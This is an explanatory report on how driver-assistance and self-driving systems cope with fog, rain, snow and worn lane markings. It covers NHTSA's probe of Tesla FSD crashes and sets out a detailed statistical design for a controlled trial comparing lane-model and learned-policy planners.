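A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour (30 metres a second) needs 45 + 64 = 109 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. At full speed it covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so a warning must come at least that long before the car would reach a stationary obstacle if braking is to prevent a collision. If fog hides the obstacle until it is 50 metres away, even an instant warning comes too late to prevent a collision by braking unless the car is travelling at no more than about 65 kilometres an hour. A useful detector therefore has to react to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears.

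A detector that reacts earlier to poor visibility usually raises more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones. Over 1,000 minutes it gives about one correct warning and ten false ones, and drivers may learn to ignore it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of true and false detections, and for the changes Tesla made to reduce false braking. It has also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

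### Tesla's update

Tesla wrote its first degradation detection system when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not the other six. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, because an earlier alert helps only a driver who has time to respond. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and its concern covers both the original system and the updated one.

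Tesla has announced a second improvement, which it calls direct photon counting. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said this eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results behind the claim. Better processing of the camera signal could plausibly help with glare as long as the sensor isn't saturated, but thick fog removes most of the contrast before the light reaches the lens. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla has also changed the cameras on older cars.

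### The July 2026 request and the state of the case

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each crash, NHTSA asked for the FSD version, road type, impact speed, the alerts the driver received and the time between the last alert and the crash. It also asked how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, warn the driver and disengage.

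A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. This rule is sensible because it prevents Tesla from excluding a crash when FSD handed over, or the driver took over, at the last moment. But it also includes some crashes in which the driver had been steering for many seconds, and telling these apart from crashes that followed a last-moment handover would require the logs.

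The definition of reduced visibility is narrower. It covers conditions that the car cannot clear, and does not include worn lane markings. NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness, so ordinary rain and night driving may fall outside it, although both matter a great deal in judging which design copes better.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's requests for information. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of them, including those for crash-by-crash data, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the analysis as under way.

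The answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of an earlier answer, so no public version existed. Tesla also withholds details from individual crash reports. After a fatal crash in Florida in September 2026, it confirmed that Autopilot or FSD had been active but did not disclose the software version, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash*.

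### Old and new planners under one name

The missing software versions matter because FSD's design changed during the period of the crashes. Tesla's release notes for version 12, which reached ordinary customers in early 2024, described a single end-to-end neural network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Motorway driving stayed on the older software until late that year.

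The Arizona crash happened on a motorway in November 2023, before either change reached customers. It almost certainly involved the older planner, so the best-known crash in the case is not evidence against end-to-end training. The date alone doesn't show which planner was involved in the other eight crashes, because in the summer of 2024 a car could have been using the new planner on city streets and the old one on motorways. NHTSA has requested both the software version and the road type, and the answers would settle this.

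Even a full list of FSD versions would not show whether the newer planner uses a lane model. NHTSA says FSD projects a path based on traffic signals and signs, vehicles, pedestrians and the road itself, a description that fits almost any design.

### Missed vehicles and missing radar

Most of the failures NHTSA describes are failures to detect vehicles or warn the driver. In its summaries, NHTSA does not report any car losing its lane. If glare hides a stopped car in the camera image, a planner with a lane model and a learned policy will both drive into it, because neither detects anything to brake for.

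Sensor choice is a more direct explanation. All the cars relied on cameras alone, which fog and dust affect much more than radar. But radar would not have prevented every crash. The Toyota in Arizona was standing still, and many older car radars ignore stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls the camera-only system "essentially blind" in low visibility, while NHTSA says more cautiously that performance degrades significantly.

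Tesla may already have evidence that would separate the effect of the sensors from that of the planner. It earlier gave NHTSA a document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. NHTSA has now asked for the test records behind it, any reduced-visibility tests from before and after Tesla dropped radar in 2021, and comparisons between versions. Such tests would come close to isolating the effect of radar if Tesla kept the rest of the software the same, but they would provide little evidence about lane models.

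FSD also differs from a driverless car in that it relies on a driver to supervise it. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were supposed to intervene. It is also concerned that FSD recommends that drivers engage it when they may be unable to supervise continuously. The same software could therefore have a worse record with inattentive drivers than with attentive ones. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on.

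Stopping is not always a safe response to a problem. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so poor visibility may not have been a factor. But if every stop were counted as a success, these stops would also have counted until the crashes happened.

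### Crashes without a distance

Nine crashes also need a denominator. The increase in risk in poor visibility is

relative risk = (n_poor / d_poor) / (n_clear / d_clear)

where n is the number of crashes and d the distance driven with FSD engaged. Suppose 5% of a system's crashes happen in poor visibility (an invented figure). If it drives 0.5% of its distance in such conditions, they make a crash about ten times as likely. If it drives 5% of its distance in them, they make no difference.

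For FSD, d_poor is unknown. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not provide it. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

Tesla's published safety figures do not fill the gap. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, and about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. These are Tesla's own counts, and they define a major collision as one in which an airbag inflates. Comparing Teslas with Teslas is fairer than Tesla's usual comparison with the US average, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. If they switch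 it off in fog, the most difficult miles are counted as manual driving. A fleet-wide average can also hide a serious weakness in fog, just as an average path error can hide one in snow.

Other claims come with no count. NHTSA's request lists a post in which Tesla replies to a customer's video by stating that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also lists a post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says that FSD can operate in all conditions. NHTSA asks Tesla whether these claims are accurate. The customer's video shows only a single drive, like the video of openpilot in a downpour.

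### PilotNet's drives in New Jersey

An older experiment comes closer to testing a learned policy on its own. NVIDIA's PilotNet (Bojarski et al., *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016) used a network of about 250,000 weights to turn a camera image directly into a steering command. It learned from about 72 hours of human driving, which included rain, snow, fog and darkness. The developers taught it to recover from drifting off course by training it on images from off-centre cameras and on shifted images like Pomerleau's.

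PilotNet steered on roads with and without lane markings. On a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, it was in control about 98% of the time. It also drove ten miles of motorway without an intervention.

NVIDIA's 98% autonomy figure for PilotNet is a share of driving time, which makes it look better than a count of failures would. If each intervention took six seconds, as NVIDIA assumed in its simulator tests, the system would need help once every five minutes on average. NVIDIA measured the figure itself and published no separate rate for rain or snow, and no pipeline with a lane model drove the same roads. The training data also included bad weather, so driving in it was not much of a distribution shift. PilotNet is good evidence that a network can steer without a lane model, but very weak evidence that such a network copes with snow better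 than a system that uses one.

### Water on the windscreen, and 36 Chinese-market cars

Test tracks allow people other than the developer to measure how often a system fails. In a study published in 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested four ordinary 2020 cars with driver assistance. A nozzle sprayed water on the windscreen to simulate heavy rain. In these conditions, the cars left their lane in 69% of lane-keeping runs and hit a stationary target car in 17% of braking runs at 25 miles an hour and 33% at 35. A windscreen dirty with insects and grime had much less effect.

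Lane-keeping products of that time generally relied on painted lines, so the result is consistent with lane models being weak in rain. But the cars were less capable than current systems, and AAA did not test a learned policy under the same spray. The test also covered only part of the problem, because it did not reproduce the reflections and standing water that real rain leaves on the road. The same software could have performed differently with the camera in another position.

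In a much larger test in China in July 2025, the car-review platform Dongchedi put 36 models with driver assistance through staged hazards on motorways and city streets. Two Teslas did best on the motorway, each passing five of six scenarios. Many of the other cars had lidar, so the extra sensor evidently did not guarantee a better result.

Dongchedi scored cars on whether they coped with hazards such as obstacles at night-time roadworks, not on how well they stayed in their lane in rain or on worn roads. Braking strategy, training data and the ability to combine sensors could all explain the ranking. There were also only six scenarios. If each counts as an independent trial, a score of five out of six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

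### Robotaxis that stay off the road

Operators of driverless taxis have to decide in advance which weather is acceptable. On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash-flood warning. When Tesla invited the first riders to its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025, it warned them that bad weather might limit the service or make it unavailable. Both companies allow for suspending service in bad weather, even though they use very different sensors and their software differs in how modular it is.

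A suspension of service is poor evidence about either design. Hours without service don't measure how often the cars failed to follow the road. The operator may have stopped service because of flooded streets, stranded passengers or caution about publicity, even if the cars could still detect their lanes.

Suspensions also distort a fleet's safety record. Suppose a fleet has one incident per million kilometres in normal weather and 20 per million in the 1% of its driving done in the worst weather (invented figures). If it drives through everything, its average is 1.19 per million. If it parks for that 1%, the average falls to 1.0, even though the cars are no better at driving in storms. A rival with the same software that kept driving would look 19% worse. To compare two robotaxi fleets in bad weather, an observer would need to know which weather each one drove in, which weather it parked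 in, and how many of its cars needed remote help or a recovery crew.

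## How to design a test that would settle the question

A controlled trial could avoid these gaps in the public record, and researchers have already tried most of its steps separately. It would have to use research systems, because the organisers need to change the software's internal parts one at a time.

### Equal sensors, data and effort

The organisers first keep everything the same except the systems' design. Every system gets one front camera and the car's own speed, but no map. All systems train on the same recordings for the same time on the same hardware, and their developers may tune them the same number of times, for instance 20. Each system must produce a path within 50 milliseconds, which rules out image features that take as long to compute as BLIP-2's.

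All systems should use the same pretrained vision network and keep it frozen. The network should be the same because the choice of image features mattered about as much as darkness in the VISTA tests. It should be frozen because further training made LTF less robust to new styles. If only the jointly trained systems changed the network, the trial would mix the effect of joint training with the effect of losing good features.

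The labelling budget is harder to equalise because only a lane model needs labelled lanes. If only the lane-based systems get labels, they have extra information about every image, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If every system gets them, the learned policy loses one of its main practical advantages, which is that it can be trained without them.

The organisers can separate the effect of the planning method from the effect of training data costs by running two rounds. In the first, every system trains on the same recordings and lane labels, even if its planner doesn't use lanes. In the second, every system has the same budget for recording and labelling. Suppose that labelling one frame takes three minutes and that an hour of recorded driving costs as much as two hours of labelling (both figures are invented). Labelling 20,000 frames then takes 1,000 hours, and a learned policy trained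 without labels gets 500 extra hours of driving instead. If the learned policy wins only in the second round, its advantage comes from cheaper training data rather than better planning.

### Four systems from two switches

The trial varies whether the planner receives a lane model and whether the path error also trains the perception step. Each system consists of the frozen vision network, a small trainable network called an adapter, and a planner.

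| System | Planner's description of the road | What trains the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-separate | fitted lane | lane labels |
| Lane-joint | fitted lane | lane labels and path error |
| Feature-separate | adapter's features | lane labels |
| Feature-joint | adapter's features | lane labels and path error |

Wang and colleagues have already built much of this. Their versions with frozen DINOv3 features all use an adapter of the same design, trained together with the planner. The adapter also enlarges the features enough to produce a top-down map of the scene, so it could plausibly produce lane lines too.

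Systems similar to three of the four combinations already drive. Müller and colleagues' policy took as input an explicit road mask from a separately trained network, much as lane-separate would take a lane. Openpilot's planner uses features from a vision network that developers froze beforehand, and PilotNet was trained as a single network without a lane model.

Lane-joint is the least familiar combination, because the correction signals from the path error have to pass back through the curve fit. The standard solution for a weighted fit makes this possible:

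β = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWx

Here β contains the curve's position, slope and curvature, and x contains the sideways positions of the detected points. Each row of X is (1, y, ½y²) for a point at distance y, and W contains the weight that the network gives each point. Every operation in the formula is differentiable, so the training software can calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the path error. If a tar seam pulls the path sideways, training can reduce the weight of the points on the seam. The formula needs points at three or more different distances. With fewer, the system cannot fit a lane and must use a fallback that the organisers set in advance, such as following the last fitted lane for two seconds and then stopping.

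Joint training could also make the lane model less accurate. For example, the network might learn to output a lane that bends around a parked van because this improves the planned path. The planner would drive well, but its input would no longer describe the actual lane. The organisers should therefore measure lane accuracy again after joint training, and disqualify any version whose lane error exceeds lane-separate's by more than, say, 5 centimetres.

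All four planners should be networks of the same size, given the same list of other vehicles and the same training in recovering from drift. This isolates the effect of the lane model but leaves out the hand-written planner of a conventional pipeline. The rule-based PDM-Lite did about as well as PlanT 2.0, but it had a perfect description of the road. A fifth system with a rule-based planner could show how well rules work when that description is faulty. A sixth could give the planner both the lane and the features, as General Motors does.

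### Twelve conditions

Pairing five kinds of weather and light with four kinds of road gives 20 combinations. Testing 12 of them would cover the most important ones.

| Weather and light | Fresh markings | Worn markings | No markings | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clear night | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rain | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fog | yes | yes | no | no |
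| Snow | yes | yes | no | no |

Only the road varies across the clear-day row, and only the weather or light varies down the column with fresh markings. The column with worn markings shows whether the two kinds of change compound, as they did for the pipeline on the straight task in CARLA. Worn paint suits this best because a faint line that a camera can detect by day may disappear in fog or at night.

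The organisers should define each condition by measurement instead of by name. Fog could mean a visibility of 100 metres, and snow could mean that half the length of each painted line is hidden. On roads without markings, surveyors have to map in advance the part of the surface a car should use, since otherwise nobody could score the drive.

The driving data used for training should include night and rain but no fog or snow, and nothing from one of the regions. Half the test routes should be in that region and half on new roads in the other regions. Wang and colleagues similarly chose 40% of navdream's scenes by road layout, used them for training with extra styles, and tested on the rest. Results in rain show how well each design learns from examples of bad weather, while results in snow show how well it copes without them, although the vision network's pretraining may have included some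 snow.

### Paired trials, then a test track

All four systems drive the same routes in closed-loop simulation, with the same starting position, traffic and weather. A run should last long enough for a slow drift to affect the result. At 72 kilometres an hour, a two-kilometre route takes 100 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for a run in VISTA. A run succeeds if the car reaches the end without leaving its surveyed lane, hitting anything or needing outside help.

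The organisers should also train several copies of each system from different random starting weights, so that a lucky or unlucky training run is less likely to be mistaken for a difference between designs. Suppose the copies' success rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure). With one copy of each system, this variation alone gives the difference between two designs a standard deviation of 2.8 points. With five copies of each, and the routes divided among them, it falls to 1.3 points.

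The test routes should stay secret until the developers have finished, so that they can't tune their systems to those routes. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, found that manufacturers can tune a system to do well at fixed test points without making it equally good just outside them (Palao, Schram and colleagues, *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*). In its research, a few traffic cones beside the road or a slightly different layout of parked cars greatly reduced some cars' ability to avoid a collision.

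A smaller set of runs on a test track then checks the simulator. At 30 runs per system in each of four conditions, this takes 480 runs. Thirty runs are too few to check a success rate, because a rate of 85% would have a margin of about ±13 points. Sideways position is a more sensitive measure. If it varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, its average can be measured to within about 7 centimetres from 30 runs.

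The necessary instruments are already standard, since Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) requires laboratories to record a car's position to within 3 centimetres, at least 100 times a second. If the track and simulator results differ on which system stays closer to its line in fog, the organisers should discard the simulated fog results. Sprinklers and fog machines can create rain and fog on the track, but snow would require a winter test site.

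### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that the trial has to detect. Suppose that one system completes 90% of its runs and another 85%. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. If every run is independent, each system needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

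n = 7.84 · (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

runs in each condition. Four systems in twelve conditions therefore need about 33,000. With 100 runs per system, the chance of detecting the same difference would be only about 19%.

Pairing reduces the number because some routes are easy or hard for every system. A route that both systems complete, or that both fail, provides no information about which is better. Only the routes where their results differ count. If d is the share of such routes and δ the difference in success rates, the trial needs about

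n = 7.84 · (d − δ²) / δ²

routes. Suppose that the better system succeeds alone on 7% of routes and the other system succeeds alone on 2%. Then d is 0.09 and δ is 0.05, so the trial needs about 275 routes per condition, or 13,200 runs in total. If the systems' failures were unrelated, d would be 0.22 and pairing would save nothing. A pilot with a few dozen routes can give a rough estimate of d before the organisers commit to a number.

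These 275 routes can show which system does better in rain. Testing whether one system loses less than the other when the weather changes from clear to rain requires comparing two differences. If d is the same in both kinds of weather, this takes about twice as many routes, or 550 per condition. The same applies to testing whether joint training changes the value of a lane model. The trial then needs 26,400 runs, still fewer than the unpaired design needs for the simpler question. At 100 seconds each, they add up to about 730 hours of simulated driving.

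The routes must be different stretches of road. If the organisers instead drove each stretch ten times with different traffic, the results would partly repeat one another. A correlation of 0.1 between the ten differences between the two systems on the same stretch would multiply the number of runs needed by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9.

Even if the designs were equally good everywhere, a test of twelve conditions would have about a 46% chance of showing at least one false difference. The organisers can limit this risk by naming one main comparison in advance, for instance the average effect of the lane model on roads with worn markings, and applying a Holm correction to the rest. This method ranks the comparisons by strength of evidence. With twelve, the strongest needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, the next 0.05/11, and so on. A simple comparison of two systems needs about 480 routes to keep 80%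 power at the strictest threshold, so 550 are enough for that too.

### Rare crashes

A trial of this size can measure how often a car leaves its lane, but not how often it has a serious crash. If crashes happen at a rate r per kilometre, the chance of driving N kilometres without one is e^(−rN). Setting this chance to 5% gives

r = ln(20) / N ≈ 3 / N

After N kilometres without a crash, the tester can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 3/N per kilometre. To show that a system has fewer than one crash per million kilometres in snow, it has to drive 3 million kilometres in snow without a crash. If snow makes up 2% of its driving, that takes 150 million kilometres overall. A fleet of 100 cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year would need 15 years. A single crash in snow raises the required distance in snow from 3 million to about 4.7 million kilometres.

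Comparing two designs takes even longer. To distinguish one crash per million kilometres from two, with the same 80% power, each system would have to drive about 24 million kilometres in snow, or 1.2 billion overall.

The 26,400 simulated runs cover about 53,000 kilometres, or 1,100 for each system in each condition. The trial therefore has to count events more frequent than crashes, such as leaving the lane, and assume that designs that leave their lane less often also crash less often. This is plausible for crashes that begin with a lane departure, but it doesn't apply to collisions with a stopped car that the camera missed.

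### Harm against the share of driving attempted

To score safe stops fairly, the organisers can plot harm against the share of driving that each system attempts. Each system reports a confidence value while it drives and stops or hands over control when the value falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold means it attempts less of the driving.

In this invented example, two systems each attempt 1,000 runs in fog. The table gives the percentage of attempted runs that end in an unsafe failure.

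| Share of runs attempted | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 10% |
| 90% | 7% | 4% |
| 70% | 6% | 1% |

System A is safer if both systems must drive every run. If both may refuse one run in ten, System B is safer, because its confidence identifies the dangerous runs much better. A system that refused runs at random would have the same failure rate however many it refused. The slope of failure rate against the share of runs refused therefore measures how well a system detects that its driving is degraded, separately from how well it drives.

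The organisers can test every threshold with one set of runs if they switch off the stopping function, let the system drive to the end, and record its confidence throughout. They can then calculate when the car would have stopped at each threshold. A warning should count only if it comes early enough to prevent the failure. A smaller set of runs with the stopping function on would show whether the stops are safe.

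Not all failures are equally harmful. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (Delcore, 2026) combines the time to an incident, its distance and the severity of the impact in one risk score. Delcore ran UniAD and another end-to-end system, ST-P3, under 24 conditions, including bad weather and sensor failures. He then trained a separate program to predict from each system's intermediate outputs how far the risk would depart from normal. All four systems in the trial could get their confidence values from a program trained this way.

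Delcore found that programs trained on severe conditions worked reliably in milder ones, but programs trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones, so the organisers should include severe artificial faults in training. Delcore also found that when cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 detected objects that did not exist. Checking only for missing detections would catch UniAD's failure but not ST-P3's.

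### Decision rules

The organisers should publish the rules for interpreting the results before the first run. They might decide that a difference of less than 5 points is too small to matter. With 550 routes and d = 0.09, the margin of error on a difference between two systems is about ±2.5 points. If one system leads by 2 points, the plausible range is −0.5 to 4.5, and the organisers call the two equivalent because the whole range is within 5 points of zero. If it leads by 4 points, the range is 1.5 to 6.5, which excludes zero and counts as a clear lead. With only 275 routes, the margin would be about ±3.5 points, and a 2-point lead would meet neither rule because its range, −1.5 to 5.5, includes zero and extends past 5.

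The trial needs two more versions of each system to show whether data or sensors matter more. One version adds lidar, and the other is trained on more driving in the test weather, for example 20 more hours. Testing both versions in the three hardest conditions adds 13,200 runs.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Both feature systems clearly lead their lane counterparts on worn and unmarked roads and in fog and snow, with no more harm at the same share of driving | a learned policy |
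| Both lane systems clearly lead their feature counterparts, on the same terms | a lane model |
| Both jointly trained systems clearly lead their separately trained counterparts | joint training, with or without a lane model |
| Lidar or extra data changes the success rate clearly more than removing the lane model does | better sensors or data |
| Every difference is too small to matter | neither design |

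More than one row can apply. For example, joint training might help both designs while lidar helps them even more. The results may also differ between conditions. If a learned policy does better on worn roads in rain and a lane model does better at roadworks, the organisers should report the two results separately instead of averaging them. If the lane systems succeed less often but refuse dangerous runs more reliably, the choice depends on how much driving the operator needs, since a robotaxi company can park its cars for a tenth of the time more easily than an ambulance service can.

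The organisers should also set a rule for interpreting the second round. If a learned policy leads only when the lane-labelling money is spent on more driving data, it is better value for money, but the result doesn't show that planning without lanes is more robust.

### What testers and regulators require now

Mallak and Maalouf's protocol is the closest to this plan in existing research. They drove every policy on the same routes with the same random seeds, 100 times in the training environment and 100 times in the changed one, and compared matched runs with a Holm correction. But all their policies planned without a lane model, so the two lane-based systems would need to be added. The protocol would also need more runs and longer ones.

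Bad weather plays a small role in consumer tests. In Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings, about 80% of the score for avoiding frontal and lane-departure collisions comes from a standard range of tests, 10% from a harder range, and 10% from robustness to variations, according to Palao and colleagues. For rain, fog, dirt and ice, a manufacturer submits its own field data to show that the function remains available, and Euro NCAP does not verify this on a track.

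The track tests take place in good conditions. Euro NCAP's lane-departure tests require a dry road, no rain or snow, visibility of more than a kilometre and standard lane markings. Daylight tests need more than 2,000 lux, and in direct sunlight the car may not drive towards or away from the sun. Laboratories also switch off lane centring, because the tests measure whether the car corrects a drift in an emergency, not whether it can follow a road.

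A working draft of the 2026 tests listed degraded lane lines as a possible variation, but Palao and colleagues report that they could not systematically measure how lane markings or darkness affected lane-departure results. They expect official testing to provide more evidence. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out track checks with headlamp glare for pedestrian collisions at night, but its lane-departure checks change where an oncoming vehicle would hit the car and how far to the side it starts.

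Even much stricter weather tests by Euro NCAP would not show which design copes better. Palao and colleagues think consumers gain little from knowing whether a failure began in perception or in planning, so they score only what the car does. That is reasonable for buyers, but it does not separate the effects of sensors, training data and lane models.

Euro NCAP grades driver-assistance systems separately from its star rating. Under its *Assisted Driving* (2026), a car can earn up to 3.75 of the 100 points for driver engagement by warning the driver that assistance has dropped because of bad conditions or a blocked or failed sensor. Of these, 2.5 points require a sound or a vibration. The points depend on the form of the warning, whereas the trial would also measure how early it comes and how many dangerous situations it misses.

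On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. A driverless system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules don't cover assisted driving, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they would not apply to openpilot or to Tesla's supervised system.

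The rules rely more on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) than on strict test methods with pass and fail limits. Japan's representative explained this to the forum in March 2026, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Manufacturers can therefore choose tests that suit their design, but two of them can meet the rules with evidence that nobody can compare.

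GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists a taxonomy of operating conditions among the topics that the first version of the rules did not address. Without one, two manufacturers could both declare that their cars drive in heavy rain but mean very different amounts of rain. The conditions measured in the trial could help fill this gap.

Two parts of the UN approach would directly support the trial. Simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, and a June 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document each tool's scope and limits. Monitoring in service could eventually supply the millions of kilometres needed to measure rare crashes, as long as operators record both crashes and the distance driven in each kind of weather.

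### Obstacles

Most commercial systems are closed, so an outside tester can drive a Tesla or ride in a Waymo but cannot remove the lane model from its planner or retrain its perception. The trial would therefore use smaller systems, and its results might not apply to a network trained on data from a large commercial fleet. A company could run the same four versions internally, but to make the results credible, it would have to publish its decision rules first and let outsiders choose the routes.

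Equal budgets also do not guarantee equally good engineering. Developers have worked on lane fitting, tracking and fallbacks for decades, and a team that specialises in learned policies may build a poor lane model without noticing. The organisers could ask supporters of each design to build their own versions within the same limits and review each other's. Each team should predict its results for every condition before testing. Euro NCAP already asks manufacturers for predictions and checks a random selection. A large gap between prediction and result may reveal a software fault before anyone mistakes it for a weakness of the design.

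Realistic weather would take more computing time than any other part of the test. Wang and colleagues needed about 960 hours of graphics-chip time to redraw navdream's 69,120 images, or 50 seconds per image. At that speed, the eight conditions with darkness or bad weather would take about 490,000 hours, assuming one camera, 20 images a second and 100 seconds per run. The generator would also have to keep each snowflake and puddle consistent from one image to the next, which was unnecessary for navdream's separate images.

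A practical compromise is to run the whole trial in a conventional simulator, which is much cheaper, repeat a few hundred runs with generated images, and use a test track to find out which method is closer to real weather.
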